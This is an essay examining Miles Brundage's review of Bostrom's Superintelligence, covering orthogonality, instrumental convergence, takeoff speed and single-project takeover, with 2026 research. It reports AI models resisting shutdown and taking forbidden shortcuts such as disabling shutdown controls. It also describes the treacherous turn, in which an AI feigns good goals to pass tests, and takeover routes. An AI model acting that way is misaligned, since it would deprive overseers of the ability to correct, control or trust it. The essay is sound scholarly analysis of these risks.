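# Miles Brundage's "Taking Superintelligence Seriously" (2015), a review of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence

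## The review, the book and the argument Brundage accepts

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) is Miles Brundage's four-page review of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. Brundage worked at Arizona State University's Consortium for Science, Policy, and Outcomes at the time. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify because it outperforms people only at chess.

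The journal *Futures* received the review in September 2014, when the book was new. Brundage revised it in July 2015, and it went online that August as pages 32–35 of volume 72. The revision let him use material from as late as June 2015, including most of the criticism of Bostrom that he cites.

Volume 72 was a special issue on catastrophic threats to humanity, with pieces on nuclear winter, underground refuges and how to feed people after agriculture collapses. Its editors, Baum and Tonn (2015), thought that earlier researchers had focused on the moral importance and size of such threats and neglected what to do about them. They put out an open call for practical work. In *Introduction*, they describe Brundage as broadly supportive of the claim that advanced AI is a major threat. They pick out one of his criticisms that fits the issue's practical focus, that Bostrom gives little guidance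 on which technologies to speed up or slow down.

### The dispute in the press

By the time of the revision, the book had become a best-seller and the subject of a public quarrel. Elon Musk had recommended it on Twitter, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) quoted Stephen Hawking, who thought full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Bill Gates, who could not understand why some people were unconcerned. Others thought such warnings were harmful nonsense. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, complained of "fear-mongering" and worried that frightened people might attack scientists like him.

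Brundage answers two opinion pieces by name. In one, for *Business Insider*, Jim Edwards promised seven reasons why Musk was wrong. The journalist Derrick Harris wrote the other for the technology site Gigaom, and Low (2014) reposted it in *When Data Becomes Dangerous*. Harris had talked to many machine-learning experts and reported that even a system for recognising dog breeds took hard manual work. He concluded that superintelligent computers were unlikely in the foreseeable future, and that governments and companies misusing personal data were the nearer danger.

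Brundage replies that such articles miss the point. He accepts that highly intelligent AI may well be decades away, but argues that keeping it safe is hard enough to need serious research now. The state of dog recognition in 2014 was evidence of how long people had to prepare, but not of how long they would need. Harris had a view on that too. He granted that people might one day set out to build such machines, but thought the danger "entirely preventable". Brundage's reply is therefore only as strong as the case that prevention is difficult, and he relies on Bostrom for that case.

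### What the "null hypothesis" is, and what it takes to refute it

Brundage describes the book using its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The paths to superintelligence are AI, the emulation of human brains on computers, genetic enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and large networks of people and machines. Bostrom thinks AI is the most likely. The dangers are his reasons for expecting a catastrophe by default, and the strategies are ways to control a superintelligent system and govern its development. Much of the book also concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and quickly goes from roughly human level to superintelligence.

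Bostrom's case for paying attention starts from surveys of researchers, but he gives them very little weight. The most-cited scientists in these surveys put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI at 5%, and within thirty years at 50%. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow sooner. But he warns that the samples were small and possibly biased, and that such opinions are unreliable. On page 21 he draws only what he calls a weak conclusion, that human-level AI has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century and some chance of coming much earlier or much later. Superintelligence might follow fairly soon, and the results could be extremely good or as bad as extinction. He writes that the topic is "worth a closer look". Brundage finds this level-headed and recommends it to newcomers.

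Bostrom argues against the view that we can "for the time being safely or reasonably ignore the prospect of superintelligence". He calls this the null hypothesis, the statistical term for the default assumption that a test tries to reject. He raises it in the preface, just after admitting that his own book is "likely to be seriously wrong and misleading", though he thinks the alternatives are substantially worse. Brundage calls the book "a persuasive demolition" of the null hypothesis, the strongest praise in his review.

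To refute a view like that, it is enough to show that superintelligence has a fair chance of arriving within the century, that the outcome could be catastrophic, and that the remedy would take a long time to find. Superintelligence does not have to be near, or even probable. Brundage can therefore call the null hypothesis demolished and still write, a few paragraphs later, that the book "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid explosion followed by a global takeover.

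Brundage also accepts that an intelligence explosion is worth strongly considering and researching today, but not necessarily that steering towards a good outcome is the "essential task of our age", as Bostrom claims near the end of the book. He gives no separate argument for this reservation, which comes straight after the objections to a fast explosion and seems to rest on them. He still thinks the book would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, because it also bears on how to make less powerful systems behave ethically, and on how not to go about it.

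### Why a superintelligence's goals would be dangerous by default

Brundage agrees most fully with the chapters on what a superintelligence would try to do. In the author's copy of *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, he introduces them by writing that several of the book's critical insights bear on "possible solutions to concerns that arise from the combination of two" theses, which he calls "important (and often misunderstood)". The journal version is missing the words "to concerns that arise from", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. A reader could easily take the two theses for the solution when they are the source of the concerns.

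One of them is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Brundage asks the reader to picture someone as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. Such a person is implausible but not self-contradictory. Bostrom's examples are machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate digits of pi.

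Much of the argument depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence", by which Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper behind this chapter, Bostrom (2012) is willing to grant that a truly rational being would see that counting grass is pointless and give it up. But he thinks a being could be intelligent without being rational in that sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Bostrom argues similarly about morality. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them and still be extremely powerful. He allows only minor exceptions.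 For instance, a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Brundage adds that with a designed artefact "we have control over its motivational system" and can mix and match goals with abilities. This goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which combinations are possible. Bostrom notes in the 2012 paper that giving a superintelligence the goal one wanted might be far from easy in practice. His caution has held up better than Brundage's claim, since developers now train their systems rather than writing the goals in by hand. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates orthogonality for trained systems, saying that success in training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an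 aversion to power.

The other claim is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some sub-goals help with almost any final goal, so agents that want very different things would probably pursue the same ones. Bostrom names five:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, since a later self with other goals would stop pursuing them
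- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions
- technological perfection, which lets the agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs
- resource acquisition, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything

Each has exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals to win a trading partner's trust, or choose not to improve its reasoning because it has good advisers.

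Brundage writes that orthogonality "doesn't matter that much in and of itself". A machine whose only goal was to count grass would be a curiosity. But if convergence also holds, the machine has reasons to gather computers to check its count and to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it a better goal. It could harm people without hating them, because they could get in its way and because they are made of, and live on, resources it could use.

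Brundage presents the danger as following from these two theses. Bostrom also relies on another premise, which comes first in his argument, that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. He then considers what that system would want, and concludes that extinction is a plausible default outcome. Brundage has doubts about the premise, so his conclusion is milder. He is persuaded that designers must take great care over a superintelligent agent's final goals to avoid a catastrophe. This holds even in a world of several rival systems, though how much harm one badly designed system could do there is a separate question.

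His examples are of goals that go wrong because of how they are worded. Like a genie, a superintelligence would by default carry out the request as worded, "not what we wished we had asked". Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, had told *The Telegraph* that an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". In a similar example from Bostrom, an AI told to make us happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom then answers the objection that such a clever machine would know this was not what we meant. It may well know, he says, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what its programmers intended. It would be interested in their intentions mainly so that it could pretend to share them until they could no longer interfere.

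### Simple safeguards, and the critic Brundage left out

If some easy precaution dealt with all this, the null hypothesis would still hold, because people could wait and apply the precaution when they needed it. This is why Brundage gives so much weight to Bostrom's criticism of simple safeguards, some of which, he notes, come from defenders of the null hypothesis. His example is the "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. Brundage reports that Bostrom found most such intuitively appealing approaches "surprisingly dangerous".

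Bostrom's discussion of testing illustrates the criticism. Developers might keep a new AI in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with good goals would behave well there, but so would one with bad goals if it were clever enough to see that good behaviour would get it released. The test cannot tell them apart, and it fails exactly when the AI is capable enough for the difference to matter. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for what happens next, when the AI with bad goals drops the pretence once it is too strong to stop.

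Brundage concedes that none of the book's better solutions was detailed enough to build soon. He values its explanation of why naive approaches fail and its pointers to research that might do better. This seems fair. Knowing that the naive approaches fail is useful even before anyone has a replacement, and the case against the null hypothesis only required showing that they fail.

Brundage cites three sceptics about the intelligence explosion (the economist Robin Hanson, the researcher Katja Grace, and Bengio) but none about the goals of a superintelligence, although at least one was available. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review by a computer scientist at New York University, appeared nine months before Brundage's revision. Davis thought it odd to assume that intelligence is more or less easy to achieve but ethics is really hard. He argued that Bostrom's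 AI, as a master manipulator of people, must understand what people think is right, and he could not see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow a morality it already understood. He suggested giving it a list of admirable dead people and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He also wanted an off switch inside the machine that it could not reach.

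Bostrom's reply to the protest about happiness answers part of this, since a system can understand a rule without having it as a goal. But the reply does not show that giving the system that goal is hard once it understands the rule. That is what Davis was asking, and Brundage does not take a side on it.

### The two theses since 2015

Critics still dispute both. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to orthogonality on the grounds that intelligence in evolved creatures is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It concludes that stories about paperclip-making machines destroying the world are highly unrealistic. Bostrom had already agreed about evolved creatures. He expected even aliens to care about food, injury and offspring, but argued that a machine need not. The objection has more force against the inference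 that such a machine is likely because it is possible, which orthogonality alone never supported.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, challenges convergence more precisely by pointing out that an agent may have many final goals at once. Self-preservation may serve one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for human preferences, so we can't infer what the agent will do without knowing its goals and their weights. An existential catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, which gives an agent with those goals a reason not to cause one. These points weaken the argument for doom by default more than they weaken Brundage's conclusion, because an agent that respects human preferences is what his careful designer would be trying to produce.

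There are now experiments as well, including one Thorstad discusses in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Confusion about the instructions may explain much of this, since the resistance disappeared when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply.

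Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove that ambiguity. They gave ten models seven realistic office and engineering tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised use of the shortcut from 4 to 37 runs in 210, even though the shortcut was forbidden in both conditions. When the shortcut was allowed, models used it less often if it served no purpose than if it was useful, roughly as an instrumental explanation predicts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not claim to have confirmed Bostrom's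 thesis, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. But they confirmed from the transcripts that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 69 of those, the model had opened the policy, or another document that set out the limits, before it acted.

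## Could an AI rapidly improve itself? The doubts from Grace and Bengio

Brundage accepted Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence would want more readily than Bostrom's claims about how quickly one could appear. He credited Bostrom with "provocative analogies and arguments" about speed, but also discussed three people who doubted them. Robin Hanson mainly questioned whether one project could leave all the others behind. Katja Grace and Yoshua Bengio questioned whether an AI working on its own design would improve as fast or as far as Bostrom expected.

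### Bostrom's model of takeoff

Bostrom uses the word takeoff for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length matters because it limits what people could do in the meantime. A slow takeoff would leave time for new laws and institutions, while in a fast one people would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared. He models the process with one equation:

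rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on what happens to the two quantities once AI reaches human level.

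*Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises Bostrom's view that some kinds of intelligence are hard to improve, but AI might be much easier. Better public health and diet soon bring steeply diminishing returns, and all the effort people put into organisations makes the world only a couple of per cent more productive each year. AI developers, however, might have everything they need for a powerful system except one insight. The system might quickly read the whole internet, or its owners might buy it more hardware.

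Bostrom also expected effort to rise, at first because a human-level system would attract interest and money. It would rise faster after what he calls the crossover, the point after which a system improves mainly through its own work rather than its developers'. A more intelligent system is a better AI researcher, so each improvement would help produce the next, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. With effort growing and recalcitrance steady or falling, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one.

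### Grace's reconstruction

Grace thought this one of the most controversial arguments in the book. She set it out in ten steps, adding that she did not think it held and inviting readers to say whether she had been unfair to it:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Effort will increase after that.
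4. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance will stay about as high until crossover.
5. Either such a high ratio produces explosive growth before crossover, or crossover is close.
6. Human-level AI will therefore reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, effort will climb ever faster as the AI becomes more capable.
8. Recalcitrance will not rise much between crossover and superintelligence.
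9. The AI will therefore go from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. Human-level AI will therefore probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

She gives page references to the book for steps 2, 3 and 7 but none for 4, 5 and 8, which look like assumptions she added to complete the argument. She considered step 5 the most controversial. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued against it, saying that faster thinking would not speed up progress much because the thinkers would soon be waiting for slower processes.

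Grace's own worry was that crossover might be a long way off, and she used Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend only 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of it, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google would need nearly 1,400 such improvements to double its speed. The feedback would become noticeable only if Google's products did much more for its staff, such as organising their thoughts and driving their cars. A 10% improvement in all of those at once might make employees almost 10% more productive, and Google would then have reached crossover. Grace found this hard to imagine, though easier for Google than for most projects.

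A commenter on her post questions step 2. Bostrom's easy gains depend on a human-level AI not having read the internet or used much hardware yet. The commenter doubts that developers would reach human level without already having made such easy improvements. AI companies did in fact train their systems on huge amounts of online text, using very large numbers of chips, long before those systems could do most human work. Those gains helped bring AI closer to human level, so they are no longer available in full to speed up later progress.

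Another comment contains what seems to me a larger objection than anything in the post.

It is probably Grace's own, since she said she would put her thoughts there. The writer grants that people would put more effort into AI as it neared human level. But effort increases on all kinds of projects all the time, and they do not come to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need to improve. Bostrom never says how much effort would grow or where crossover lies. At least one of these would have to be unusual for a project to take over the world, and readers cannot tell whether either is without numbers.

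### What Brundage reported

Brundage's review includes little of this. He writes that Grace doubts the crossover point and that she finds "surprisingly little empirical evidence" of a strong relationship between a technology's funding and its later progress. In her post, these are separate points. She bases her doubts about crossover on the Google example, which he leaves out. Her remark about funding concerns an earlier stage, when human-level AI attracts investment and the extra money is supposed to speed up the work.

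Her evidence was also more limited than his sentence suggests. Grace had looked at one case, renewable energy, which she picked before she knew the results. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, yet the measures of progress she plotted showed little sign of it, and she called some of them "shockingly straight". She asked what was going on and said she had not looked any further. The research may have taken decades to pay off, for example, or government money may have been a small part of the total effort. Brundage made an unexplained result from one industry read like a finding about technology in general. He thanks Grace in his acknowledgments for comments on earlier versions, so she may have seen the passage and been content with it, or he may have written it later.

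### Bengio's wall of complexity

Bengio's doubt was about recalcitrance. Brundage quotes him from *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (Popular Science, 2015), for which a journalist asked several researchers about superintelligence. Bengio saw good mathematical reasons why AI research might one day face "a kind of wall (due to exponentially growing complexities)", which human intelligence might also face.

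In chess, for example, a player usually has about thirty legal moves, so a program that checks every possibility needs about thirty times as much computing power to look one move further ahead. If intelligence in general works like this, a huge increase in computing power and knowledge would make a machine only slightly more intelligent. Bengio thought this could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours. That comparison is weak, because their brains differ from ours in structure as well as size.

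If the wall exists, Bengio expected computers to be "as smart as humans" with quick access to far more knowledge, though he added that people might have that access too by then. He offered the wall only as a hypothesis, and he thought nobody could do better than "informed guesses" on the question.

A wall would make step 8 of Grace's reconstruction false, because recalcitrance would rise steeply before the AI became superintelligent. This doubt is more radical than Grace's, because superintelligence may still arrive after a long period of ordinary progress if crossover is far away, but a wall close to human level would prevent it from arriving at all. Even so, the possibility of a wall does not justify the null hypothesis. To ignore superintelligence safely, people would need good grounds for thinking that the wall exists. Brundage thought that settling such disagreements would require a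 rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can improve, and that the field had no consensus on one.

A year later, Bengio told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, of a different reason for doubt. Asked about AI improving itself, he replied that people did not build AI that way at the time. A machine learned from millions of examples and improved "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways". His answer described the methods of 2016 and is now badly out of date, since AI systems help to develop their successors.

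In 2023 Bengio changed his mind about the danger and began to warn of catastrophe. He went on to lead an annual international report on AI safety. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* is about how hard it had become to keep that report up to date. Bengio can hold his new position and still believe in the wall, because machines no more intelligent than people could still be very dangerous if they knew far more, worked faster and ran in millions of copies.

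### A modern form of the question

Researchers now put both doubts into a single equation. The philosopher Toby Ord sets it out in a paper that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026. In Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the standard model is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of an AI system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When r is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest, and when r is below 1, growth is slower. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Something would stop the process first, but the equation might fit well until then.

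Recent models derive r from the economist Charles Jones's description of technological growth, which uses two opposing effects. λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. It is at most 1, and usually less, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power multiplied by A, which here stands for how efficiently the systems use it. With computing power fixed, the equation gives r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is explosive only if λ is larger than β, which in Bostrom's terms means that the effort has to grow faster than the problem gets harder.

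For example, let λ be 0.7, so that doubling the researchers gives about 1.6 times as much progress, and let β be 0.5. Then r is 1.2. Swap the two numbers and r is 0.8. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, A grows as follows:

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

If r is 0.8, A reaches 32 in five years. If r is 1.2, it reaches 32 in half that time and becomes infinite at five years. Whether progress is steady or explosive therefore depends on a modest difference in two quantities that are hard to measure.

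Bengio's wall would mean that each step up in A makes further progress exponentially harder, for example dA/dt = e^(−A). Starting from 1, A would then take 4.7 years to reach 2, another 12.7 to reach 3, and another 34.5 to reach 4.

Ord points out that the standard model is about efficiency. An explosion in A would mean an enormous amount of AI labour, but not necessarily more intelligent AI. So even if Bengio is right about the wall, there could still be an explosion of this kind, with a vast and growing workforce of machines that are each about as intelligent as a person.

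Ord mainly criticizes the equation for treating improvement as continuous, when in practice it comes in rounds. An AI helps design a successor, developers train the successor, and it then helps design the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that growth can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If rounds have a minimum length, growth can't reach a singularity, however large the improvement in each round.

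He illustrates this with a model from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In the model, AI systems do the research that doubles computer speeds, and they run on the faster computers themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and there are infinitely many doublings before the end of the fourth year. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the process settles at four doublings a year. Speeds then increase sixteenfold each year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

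Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each round of improvement must take. New chip-making machinery can take decades to design, and better training methods take months. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he doubts that this would lead to much improvement if the model itself stayed the same. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives software the shortest delays and chip production the longest. If every round requires months of training, a takeoff could still plausibly last months or years, but one lasting minutes to days is hard to believe. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

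### The evidence in 2026

Effort has grown, as Bostrom predicted. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes labs and investors organising around recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of a rival lab, to lead its work on the subject, and a start-up named Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. It is less clear whether AI is speeding up its own development, and Google DeepMind has given two rather different answers.

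In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

In late November the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI systems were helping researchers design, tune and debug their successors, and that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next models.

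These accounts can be reconciled. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs without people, and four variants of one generation of models are weak evidence that generations are arriving faster. Grace's Google example also shows how AI can do a lot of the work without speeding up development very much. If programming takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, making it instantaneous speeds up development by only a quarter. Ord likewise said, in an interview that traeai reposted, that even instantaneous programming might not change timelines much, because AI would also have to help with the harder parts of research.

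The October finding is the better evidence of the two because it concerns the speed of the whole process. It suggests that Google had not reached crossover, but it does not show that crossover is far away, since the effect of automation grows sharply as the human share of the work shrinks. Ord also shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

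Mathematics offers some evidence about Bengio's wall. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry among the year's developments. AI systems went on to settle many other problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. If there is a wall, it does not stop machines from outdoing the best human experts in at least one demanding field, though it could still exist at a higher level of ability. The systems may also have succeeded through speed, wide knowledge and many parallel attempts, which Bengio's hypothesis allows.

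Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI progress, because a computer can check a proof and developers can use the result to train the next system. Ord suspects that progress may level off in fields without such a check. AI research is partly checkable. A lab can measure whether a new training method uses less computing power, but it may need years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

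## Could one AI project take over the world? The doubt from Hanson

Bostrom thought a rapid takeoff could put one project so far ahead of its rivals that nobody could stop it. Much of his case for catastrophe depends on this lead, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. Brundage neither accepted nor rejected this part of the book.

### From a lead to a takeover

The argument depends on how long the takeoff lasts relative to the leading project's head start. In the historical examples Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). A takeoff shorter than that would be over before anyone else's began.

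Suppose one project reaches human-level AI on 1 January and its nearest rival does so on 1 July. If the takeoff lasts a month, the leader has a superintelligence by February, five months before the rival's takeoff starts. It could spend those months sabotaging the rival or moving out of reach. If the takeoff lasts three years, the rival starts six months into the leader's takeoff, and the two then develop side by side for two and a half years. In that time other projects can join them, ideas can leak between companies, and governments can step in.

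But Bostrom points out that even in a long takeoff, if growth accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader might still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. To see how large this effect could be, suppose superintelligence means being 1,024 times as capable as a human-level system, and each project needs 36 months to get there. The table compares steady exponential growth with accelerating growth (the standard model dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2). The rival starts six months late in both cases.

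| Months since the leader started | Steady: leader | Steady: rival | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 18 | 32 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 323 | 102 | 6 | 3 |
| 36 | 1,024 | 323 | 1,024 | 6 |

With steady growth, the leader is always about three times as capable as the rival. With accelerating growth, the leader is only twice as capable after thirty months but about 170 times as capable six months later, so an observer in month thirty would have had little warning of how large the gap would become.

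The winner would still have to use its advantage. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to form a "singleton", a single global decision-maker strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. One of his reasons is that people avoid huge risks. A commenter on Grace's post applies this to the first years of nuclear weapons, when only the United States had them. The country would probably have refused an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but a machine indifferent to risk might accept it.

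### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, read the book in July 2014 and objected on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had been arguing about the same scenario, which they called "foom", with Eliezer Yudkowsky since 2008, when the two shared the blog. Hanson was puzzled that only two of the few dozen reviews of the book he found online mentioned the problem.

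To Hanson, intelligence just meant being good at many mental tasks. He thought a brain or a computer achieves this by combining many modules, each suited to particular work, and that a system with broad abilities probably needs thousands of good ones. Inventing better software is also a broad task, so a much better inventor would need much better versions of all those modules. Hanson did not expect a clever overall design to provide a shortcut, because as a researcher he had never seen the choice among reasonable architectures make a huge difference.

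These improvements also come from all over the world. A team that finds one usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets everyone else build on the result. If better software makes it easier to write even better software, the rest of the world benefits too. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but Hanson thought it would then lose the revenue it needed to grow.

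To take over the world, a project would have to grow faster than the world does, which means innovating more than everyone else combined. Hanson could not see how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would manage that. He compared it to industry, which took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming and would involve iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry himself and using it to make everyone obey him.

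Hanson allows one exception, the emulation of a human brain. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last improvement could bring a sudden gain. It would move a lot of existing intelligence into machines at once, without anyone having to invent the modules one by one. Hanson set this case aside because Bostrom thought it fairly likely that ordinary software would succeed before emulation did.

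Hanson disputed the idea of a local explosion, in which one small project goes within weeks from being weaker than a person to ruling the world. He did not deny that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly everything, or that they might greatly speed up economic growth. Bostrom's claim was less extreme than the one Hanson disputed, since he also thought a takeoff of months or years likely. Hanson's objection still applies to a takeoff of that length, because the world economy takes about fifteen years to double.

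Brundage quotes the core of this argument accurately but leaves out both the exception and Hanson's acceptance of faster growth overall. He also judges Bostrom more kindly than Hanson does. In a note added that November, Hanson complained that Bostrom gave no argument for expecting foom and just assumed that readers found it likely enough. The complaint is unfair, because Bostrom does give an argument, which Grace reconstructs in ten steps, though several of the steps are doubtful.

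Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quantified Hanson's problem in a guest section of Grace's post. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A team with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold increase. AI companies have grown far beyond a billion dollars since 2014, which makes Hanson's starting point of a tiny project less realistic.

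### Is AI research a skill like any other?

If one skill speeds up progress in all the others, a project that gets very good at it may not need thousands of separate breakthroughs. Hanson had considered this in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, where they discussed UberTool, an imaginary firm that improves its own tools until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that such a firm had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of brains. In 2014 Hanson added that learning is hundreds of specific skills, and that a small project could not be much better at every one of them.

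In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research is one of the skills machines can master. Patel argues that it resembles mathematics because developers can check many of the answers and give an AI thousands of rounds of practice. He expects progress to become radically faster once AI is as good at this research as the best people.

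The way developers now build AI also counts against Hanson. One training run produces a model that can write code, prove theorems and translate, so a developer can improve many skills together, though not all equally. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. But when their organisation, Epoch AI, gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, it concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs.

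A general improvement gives one project an advantage only if its rivals cannot copy it. Hanson thought that a project had to choose between secrecy and revenue, but an AI company can largely avoid that choice by selling the use of a model while keeping the model and the training methods to itself. For example, METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could "accelerate other AI developers".

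A project might also take over without out-producing the world. Commenters on Grace's post cite Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered large empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Disease helped them, and so did many local allies who wanted the old rulers gone. One commenter suggests that an AI could also find human allies, for example by advising one side in a war. Christiano is more sceptical, and thinks governments are more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the reverse.

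Hanson still held this view in 2023. He argued that few technologies advance in big jumps, few improve abilities broadly, and few are kept secret by one project for long, so a technology that does all three must be rarer still. He also thought that owners who tested and monitored a profitable AI would notice if its values changed radically. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a counterargument, since an AI that hides its goals may pass the tests. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply, quotes Hanson's forecast for the whole economy. He expects a transition lasting about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the economy may double every few months or faster.

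### How far apart are the projects now?

The easiest gap to measure is between the best closed models, which people can use only through a company, and the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and finds when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship open-weight models had similar gaps at release, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so these figures don't show the closed models' lead growing steadily.

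The gap is larger in cybersecurity, which would matter in a takeover. In October, Barry reported for Epoch AI that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

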